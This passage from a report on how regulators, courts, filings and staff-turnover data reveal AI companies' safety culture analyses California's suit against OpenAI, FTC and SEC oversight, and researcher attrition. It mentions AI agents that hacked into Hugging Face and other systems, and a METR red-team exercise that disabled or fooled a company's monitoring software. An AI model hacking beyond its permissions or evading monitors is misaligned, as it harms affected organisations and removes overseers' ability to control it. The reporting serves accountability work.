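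NPR also reports that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in the autumn but denies punishing them for being outspoken, NPR reported in October.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI objected that California seemed to be targeting it alone for a problem that all the major AI developers have found, in a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). It said that since July it had, among other steps, published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

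The first point has some merit. According to NPR, Anthropic and Meta have both found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. If companies with different leaders and reputations for caution have the same problem, OpenAI's culture can't be the whole explanation. But all three companies might have cultures that favour speed. Comparing how long each company took to notice the problem, and what it did next, would help distinguish these possibilities.

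The list of improvements is better evidence about OpenAI after the attack than before it. METR's independent report did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, which are central to the dispute.

#### What the case could bring out

No court has ruled on the allegations. If the court allows the case to proceed despite OpenAI's first objections, the state can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The state could ask who approved the restart of testing on 7 July and whether anyone objected. METR's agreed questions did not cover these points. Californian courts can also order a company to produce personnel files, which the Baker Panel could not do at BP, but they weigh employees' privacy first.

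The fines may not deter OpenAI. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted, for example, each person misled by a false statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter most. The company has called the attack a "warning shot" and pledged to spend more on safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), and a judge could make that pledge enforceable.

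Other plaintiffs want similar orders. Four days before California sued, four non-profits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs suing under this law have to show that they lost money or property. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, has asked a court to stop it from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, OpenAI would have outside reviewers it could not dismiss.

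A complaint can also repeat evidence that is already public. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private plaintiff alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing of the model GPT-4o into a week. If discovery produced internal messages supporting this, they would be excellent evidence about culture. But the complaint also quotes Jan Leike's remark about "shiny products" from his 2024 resignation, so a reader who treats the lawsuit as confirming Leike's account is counting the same evidence twice.

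### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

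The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. To judge deception, it compares what a company told the public with what the company did, much as Argyris compared stated values with values in use. An executive who has said in interviews that safety staff can stop a launch would have to say under oath whether they have ever stopped one. But a claim counts as deceptive only if it could mislead customers in a way that affects their choices. A company that promotes reckless people but never says anything about its promotions may not have deceived anyone.

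FTC investigators keep most of what they collect confidential, so outsiders will probably learn little unless the commission sues or reaches a settlement. A settlement can also change how a company is run. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to create an independent privacy committee on its board. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying. He also lost the power to remove the officers in charge of privacy compliance, which only the committee could now do, and heads of safety at AI companies have no comparable protection.

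Facebook's history also shows that audits ordered by a regulator can be unreliable. Under an earlier settlement with the FTC, the accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme every two years. PwC found the controls effective for a period that included months when Facebook knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained millions of users' data. Facebook chose and paid PwC, and the assessment relied heavily on the company's own description of its controls.

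### What companies must tell investors

A company that sells shares to the US public has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then regular reports. Outsiders know Anthropic's executive pay and the exact powers of its trust from its filings. Companies' filings also have to cover large transactions between the company and its leaders, lawsuits and the main risks to the business.

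The rules on departures are especially useful for judging leadership. If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, the company generally has four business days to disclose the resignation, describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. So a director who left Anthropic's board over a reckless launch could make the reasons public. A listed company must also report the departure of a chief executive or finance chief, but most heads of safety aren't covered. Their departures must be reported only if they are among the company's named top executives, and even then the company needn't give a reason.

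Liability makes a registration statement more trustworthy than a blog post. Investors can sue if it contains an important false statement or a misleading omission. The company may have to pay even if the mistake was innocent, but directors can defend themselves by showing they investigated carefully. For most other public statements, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

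Regulators can penalize companies for misleading safety claims. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that they had misled investors about the 737 MAX after its crashes, without admitting or denying the findings. Boeing had assured the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, but the SEC said the company already knew that a flight control system posed a continuing safety problem.

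Vaguer claims carry much less legal risk for the company. US courts often dismiss phrases such as "safety is our highest priority" as puffery, meaning they are too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. Such phrases deserve no more weight in a filing than on a website. Statements that could be shown to be false, such as a claim about who can stop a release, are more useful to a reviewer. The long lists of risks are hard to interpret because lawyers include nearly everything that could go wrong. A warning that safety failures might harm the business is therefore little evidence of an actual problem.

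OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering in June 2026, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). Confidential filing lets the SEC comment on drafts before investors see them. But when the chip maker Cerebras prepared to list its shares, its filing disclosed ties to people who have led OpenAI, ArcaMax reported. A coalition of campaign groups says that Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras, which does business with OpenAI, and calls this evidence of self-dealing. Holding shares doesn't prove self-dealing, but a fit and proper test would require OpenAI to explain how it kept those people out of decisions about Cerebras.

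### The White House accord and Congress

Outsiders learn much less from the accord that six technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls", and NPR calls it nonbinding. No reported term requires the companies to disclose those controls to anyone, and OpenAI has already presented its agreements with evaluators as honoring the accord.

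The signatures could still matter in court. If a company advertises that independent auditors check its models and then turns them away, a regulator might call the advertisement deceptive. California is making a similar argument about OpenAI's earlier safety promises. A careful company lawyer would therefore prefer the accord's wording to a specific pledge.

President Trump would rather rely on such promises than on state laws. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so overriding the states requires Congress or a judge. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California Attorney General Bonta says in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)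 that he has opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation.

Supporters of a single federal standard argue that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. Their argument is reasonable for incident reports, which have different deadlines in different states. Opponents reply that Congress keeps proposing to remove the states' rules without agreeing on its own. The wording of a federal law would determine how much outsiders could still learn. A law that overrode only AI-specific state rules could end California's requirement to publish frameworks, and Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place. Bonta's suit might survive such a law because it relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to every kind of business.

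Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a government testing programme and hand over code, training data and other information on request. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced the same month, would instead let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill would help more staff talk to officials. None of these three federal bills would require a company to report how it pays or promotes people.

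Congress can also collect evidence without passing a law, since its committees can call witnesses and issue subpoenas. METR has testified that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). A committee could ask the companies' own safety staff whether they had wanted better monitoring.

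### Compelled and voluntary evidence

Legal powers help most when a company may be lying. Witnesses who lie under oath commit a crime, and a company that destroys messages after learning of an investigation can face severe penalties. An embedded evaluator who suspects that a manager has hidden a file can complain, publish or leave, but a court can order a search for it.

Information that regulators and courts force out usually arrives late. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for a government, but a trial could still be years away. Sutskever's account of why OpenAI's board removed Altman came out in a deposition nearly two years later. By then AI companies have replaced their models several times, and often they have also replaced the people in charge of safety. By contrast, METR's researchers at Anthropic might hear about a disputed launch on the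 day it happens.

People also become guarded when the law forces them to disclose information. A company's lawyers tend to read each request narrowly and prepare witnesses to answer only what they are asked. For example, OpenAI gave a thin response to California's subpoenas, if the state describes it fairly. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR. Employees are more likely to describe an awkward meeting to someone they work alongside than to a prosecutor who may use their words against their employer.

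The material that investigations and lawsuits make public is also selective. Investigators ask about possible breaches of the law, and plaintiffs publish what helps their case. Lyn reports that the 42 state attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI in June were worried about harm to customers, so they asked for documents on advertising, user data, flattery by chatbots and company policies. A company might satisfy all those requests without producing anything about how it treats staff who object. A reviewer should read the defendant's reply and look for the full document behind any quotation, since one angry message among thousands may not be typical.

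A larger problem is that lawsuits can discourage openness. NPR reports that California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, so a competitor that had the same accidents and published nothing might have been harder to sue. Companies may decide to write less down and give evaluators less to find. US aviation law partly addresses this problem by barring the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so that investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays. Lawyers can still get the underlying facts in other ways. AI companies have no equivalent protection, so anyone who wants to sue can draw on METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

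Evaluators and officials could make up for some of each other's limitations. An evaluator inside a company can learn which meeting mattered and which records exist, and a regulator can then demand a specific document that the company has refused to show. Bonta's office has invited anyone with information about incidents like the Hugging Face attack to get in touch. A tip about a single approval message from early July could help his investigators more than another broad subpoena.

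## How does competition for AI researchers distort the evidence?

Even complete personnel records would be hard to interpret now, because AI companies are bidding against one another for the same people. A resignation or a pay rise may reflect a rival's offer more than how a company treats its careful staff.

### The market

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began offering some senior AI researchers hundreds of millions of dollars each to join Meta, with a few offers as high as $1 billion, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including one of the creators of ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that August by giving some research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, a few worth millions, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. It also decided to drop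 a rule that made new employees wait six months before their shares started to vest.

OpenAI's British arm spent an average of £2.3 million on each of its 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Anthropic spent about $322,000 per employee in the third quarter of 2026 alone, nearly two thirds of it in stock, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Anthropic's figure includes payroll taxes and benefits, and a few very large awards can raise any average, so a typical engineer probably gets much less.

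Companies also hire people in groups. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between frontier developers from January 2025 to August 2026. Meta made 24 of those hires, including all three people in OpenAI's Zurich office. The count is rough because it leaves out unreported moves. In January 2026, three executives left Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, and quickly joined OpenAI (Brandom, 2026, *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*). Group moves also happen in China. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

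The table compares four developers. The retention figures come from the investment firm SignalFire, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The other figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers and engineers through public information, and appear in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Company | Staff still there after two years | Hires for each departure | Yearly growth in researchers and engineers |
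|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not reported |

Anthropic's first place on every measure is weaker evidence of a happy workforce than it looks. SignalFire's figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so most of their two years had passed before Meta's campaign began. The number of hires per departure also depends on how fast a company is growing, not only on how many people leave. If two companies of 100 people each lose ten, and one hires 220 while the other hires 20, their ratios are 22 and 2, although the same share of staff left both.

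### Why people leave, and why they stay

Five current and former Google DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for recent departures from the company. Meta and Microsoft were offering a lot of cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that were not yet publicly traded. Morale was low, and some people were frustrated with Google's position in the AI race. Others had joined to do open-ended science but ended up building products.

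Only some of these reasons concern values, and none is plainly about safety. A possible exception is DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing research, which reportedly made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products. Someone who left over those rules might have been worried about safety, or might simply have wanted to publish more papers.

Outsiders often get no explanation for departures. When two xAI co-founders quit in February 2026, at least five colleagues announced they were leaving within about a week, and CNN (2026) could not establish why the co-founders had left. xAI was merging with SpaceX at the time, which gave people financial as well as personal reasons to reconsider their jobs.

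Money can also keep unhappy people in their jobs. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that on 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion more than the cost of exercising them. Roughly half of that value had not vested, and employees who leave normally forfeit unvested options. An engineer with serious doubts about a launch might therefore stay another year and keep quiet.

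Share sales weaken that hold. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic have sold about $14 billion of shares privately over five years. Companies arrange these sales partly to keep staff who want cash for their shares, but people who have cashed out can also afford to resign.

Reviewers should compare the dates of departures with the dates on which staff could sell shares. Anthropic's listing terms let eligible employees sell up to 10% of their covered shares from the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. If many people leave next spring, they may have been waiting for the second date.

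### When 14 of 30 safety staff leave

Suppose a company has 30 safety staff, of whom 20% leave in a normal year. A reviewer would expect about six departures but finds 14. If each person decides independently, the chance of at least 14 departures is

P(X ≥ 14) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to k = 30,

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 30. The answer is about 0.09%, or roughly one year in 1,100. A reviewer might conclude that something has gone badly wrong.

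But colleagues don't decide independently whether to leave. Suppose eight of the 14 who left worked on one team, and a rival hired the whole team. The other six came from the remaining 22 staff, and a group of that size would lose six or more people by chance about 27% of the time. The loss of the team is then the only unusual event the reviewer has to explain.

The result also depends on the normal departure rate, which is hard to know in a changing market. SignalFire's figures imply that about 11% of staff left Anthropic each year and about 20% left Meta, but those rates predate the boom. The next table shows how much the result changes under different assumptions.

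| Assumption | Chance of 14 or more departures |
|---|---|
| Everyone decides independently, and 20% normally leave | 0.09% |
| Everyone decides independently, and 30% normally leave | 4% |
| Eight people always move together, and everyone has a 20% chance of leaving | 5% |

A cluster of departures can still be a warning about safety. The eight may have followed a manager who resigned over a reckless launch. During the 2024 exodus of safety researchers from OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that the removal of three safety-focused directors had "sealed the deal" for him. If several colleagues leave over the same event, their departures will look much like a team hire in the statistics.

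Comparing safety staff with capability staff at the same company helps because both groups get offers from the same rivals. If 70 of 200 capability staff (35%) also left that year, the safety staff's rate of 47% is 12 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to +31 points, so the whole gap could be chance. If only 40 of the 200 left, the gap is 27 points and the interval runs from 8 to 45, so the reviewer should look for something that specifically affected safety staff. Both intervals again assume that each person decided independently whether to leave, so the reviewer should repeat the comparison without the team that left together.

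The reviewer should also count people who moved to other work inside the company, since a company could lose half its safety team to its own product groups and report no attrition. Anthropic's draft prospectus acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Where researchers go is also evidence of why they left. A researcher who triples their pay by moving to Meta may have had no complaint about their old employer, while one who takes a large pay cut to join a non-profit probably had a reason other than money. Moves between similar safety jobs are harder to interpret. Brandom reported in January that Anthropic was continuing to draw alignment researchers away from OpenAI. Those researchers may have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, but its shares were also rising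 quickly.

Finally, the reviewer can ask the people who left, preferably in private and some months later. It is better to ask whether they had another offer before they decided to go, and whether they would have stayed if the company had matched the pay, because "Why did you leave?" tends to get a polite answer. If several people say no to the second question and describe the same disputed launch, that is much better evidence than the attrition rate.

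### Growth and the timing of reviews

Anthropic had roughly 940 staff when 2025 began and 5,300 at the end of September 2026, IBTimes UK reports, so at least 82% of its workforce had joined within the previous 21 months.

Zeki's growth rates suggest a similar pattern among researchers and engineers. If a group grows steadily at a yearly rate g and nobody leaves, the share who joined within the past year is g ÷ (1 + g). That comes to 60% at Anthropic, 49% at OpenAI and 21% at Google DeepMind. Replacing people who leave would usually raise these shares.

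New employees learn an organisation's real priorities by watching which choices managers reward, as Zohar and Luria argued. At a company where most people are new, those managers may have arrived three months before they did, so careful habits can disappear without anyone deciding to abandon them.

When a company hires quickly, its average survey score can hide a decline among existing staff. Suppose 80% of a company's 1,000 staff say they could object to a launch without harming their careers. A year later, the company has 2,520 staff. The figure has fallen to 60% among the original 1,000, but it is 90% among the 1,520 newcomers, who have never seen a disputed launch, so the overall score is still 78%. Reviewers should therefore report results by joining date and survey some of the same people twice.

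This is a problem for the timetable that Brundage and colleagues propose. They class safety culture among the slower-moving parts of a company and suggest a deep review once or twice a year. That seems reasonable for a company growing at Google DeepMind's rate. At Anthropic's rate, 60% of the researchers and engineers at each annual review would have joined since the previous one. With a review every six months, the figure would be 37%.

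They could reply that the deeper parts of a culture depend on its leaders, who change less often than the staff. Anthropic's founders still control the company and can shape whom it hires and promotes, so their assumptions may outlast several waves of recruits. But leaders can also change suddenly. On one afternoon in August 2026, Google DeepMind lost its long-time chief scientist and several other senior researchers to a new start-up, and Demis Hassabis said he would hand day-to-day control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu. A review written that July would have quickly become out of date about who led the lab.

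In the same proposal, Brundage and colleagues sensibly recommend letting audit conclusions lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, and adding reviews after events such as a release or a serious incident. Reviewers could treat a new chief executive, the departure of a head of safety or the loss of a whole team the same way. They could also run a short staff survey every quarter and keep the long interviews for the annual review.

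### Hasty hiring and retention pay

A company that expects a rival to make a candidate an offer soon has a reason to skip reference checks. It is unclear whether AI companies do this. TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* cites a technology executive who has seen the time to fill some roles rise from two or three months to between four and six. The executive also names AI safety researchers among the people companies pursue most aggressively.

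Those figures describe the wider market and may not apply to frontier developers. A slow search can also end in a hasty choice if a post stays empty for five months and the company then has three days to secure the only good candidate. For each hire, a reviewer can ask for the dates of the first contact, the last reference check and the offer. When a company has hired a group, the reviewer should ask whether it checked each person or relied on the group's leader. Brandom described the Thinking Machines departures as abrupt and seemingly acrimonious, so it would be useful to know whether OpenAI asked both sides what went wrong.

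Retention bonuses make pay harder to interpret. If a company pays $5 million to keep an engineer who once bypassed a safety check, colleagues may conclude that the company doesn't mind. But it may have been paying for a skill that only a few dozen people have, and it might have paid a careful engineer with the same skill just as much. Companies also compete for safety researchers, so a large raise for one of them may reflect a rival's offer rather than new respect for their work.

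Pay is better evidence of a company's priorities if the company refuses to match outside offers. TechRepublic reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei said Anthropic would not match Meta's offers, because paying one person ten times more than an equally skilled colleague would violate its principles of fairness. If Anthropic keeps to that, differences in pay between its safety and capability staff are more likely to reflect its own priorities. At other companies, the reviewer should separate retention awards from ordinary pay, then ask whether the company has ever let a star researcher go because of careless conduct. One such case would be good evidence of its safety culture, because the company would have given up someone its rivals wanted.

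### Can competition make companies safer?

Companies have to offer scarce researchers what they want, and some researchers want caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

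This is a plausible way for good practices to spread, but Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies. An outsider could test the claim by choosing one practice, recording when each company adopted it, and asking each company's recruiters what candidates had told them beforehand. Other pressures would complicate the test. For example, OpenAI promised evaluators employee-level access after Anthropic did, but also after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

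Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, thinks the dynamic usually has good effects but doubts what the recruits say. A candidate who wants to pass Anthropic's interview has a reason to praise the practice, and may then give the same explanation to the company they turned down. That company then overestimates how much researchers care about the practice. The mistake may do no harm if it leads the company to adopt something useful, but recruits' stated reasons are still poor evidence of why they joined. By Wilson's figures, Anthropic's valuation rose from $58 billion to $900 billion in roughly a year, so someone who cared only about money might have made the same choice.

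Scandals may have a similar effect. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that companies are scared their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. His examples include a draft federal bill, which Anthropic had circulated privately, that would have overridden many state AI laws. After fierce criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part, although Wiblin thinks the changes it has described are too narrow. It isn't clear how much of the pressure came from employees.

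Staff can also use this power for other purposes. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 to get Sam Altman back, without knowing exactly why the board had removed him. If cautious researchers keep moving to the company they trust most, fewer people will be left at the others to object to a bad launch, so Anthropic might become safer while the industry as a whole does not.

### Who staffs the reviewers?

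Review organisations need some of the same experts as the companies they review. Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of experts as small and note that many of them own shares in AI companies. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under review and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Even this rule is awkward when a former employee holds shares in a private company that are hard to sell quickly. To enlarge the pool, they suggest training academics and graduate students to work on audits part-time.

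METR does not seem short of applicants. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes strong interest from candidates and lists recent hires from leading PhD programmes, along with an experienced chief operating officer. But the report is an update for supporters, so it is likely to be upbeat, and keen applicants may lack the experience an investigation needs. The report also describes how a single METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. If a company hired that researcher away, METR might struggle to repeat the work.

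METR relies on donations, so it can't offer shares that might make an employee rich, while Anthropic's average cost per employee is running at nearly $1.3 million a year. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic one day might soften criticism of the company without being corrupt. A former employee who becomes an evaluator may be reviewing friends or a system they helped to build.

Banning all moves between AI companies and review organisations would be a mistake, because people who have worked inside a company know where to look and which explanations to doubt. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, with an exception where a long period would exclude too many experts. A recent employee could then work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. Review organisations could also require anyone who starts discussing a job with a company to report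 it and stop reviewing that company the same day. They could publish a list of staff who have moved in either direction, so that readers of an old report can see whether anyone who wrote it now works for the company it covers.

The shortage should be less serious for reviews of safety culture than for tests of models. Most of the work consists of interviewing people, reading minutes and comparing records. A review team could recruit mostly nuclear inspectors and organisational psychologists, whom AI companies are not trying to hire with offers of hundreds of millions of dollars. It would still need two or three people who have trained frontier models, partly to recognise when a technical excuse makes no sense.
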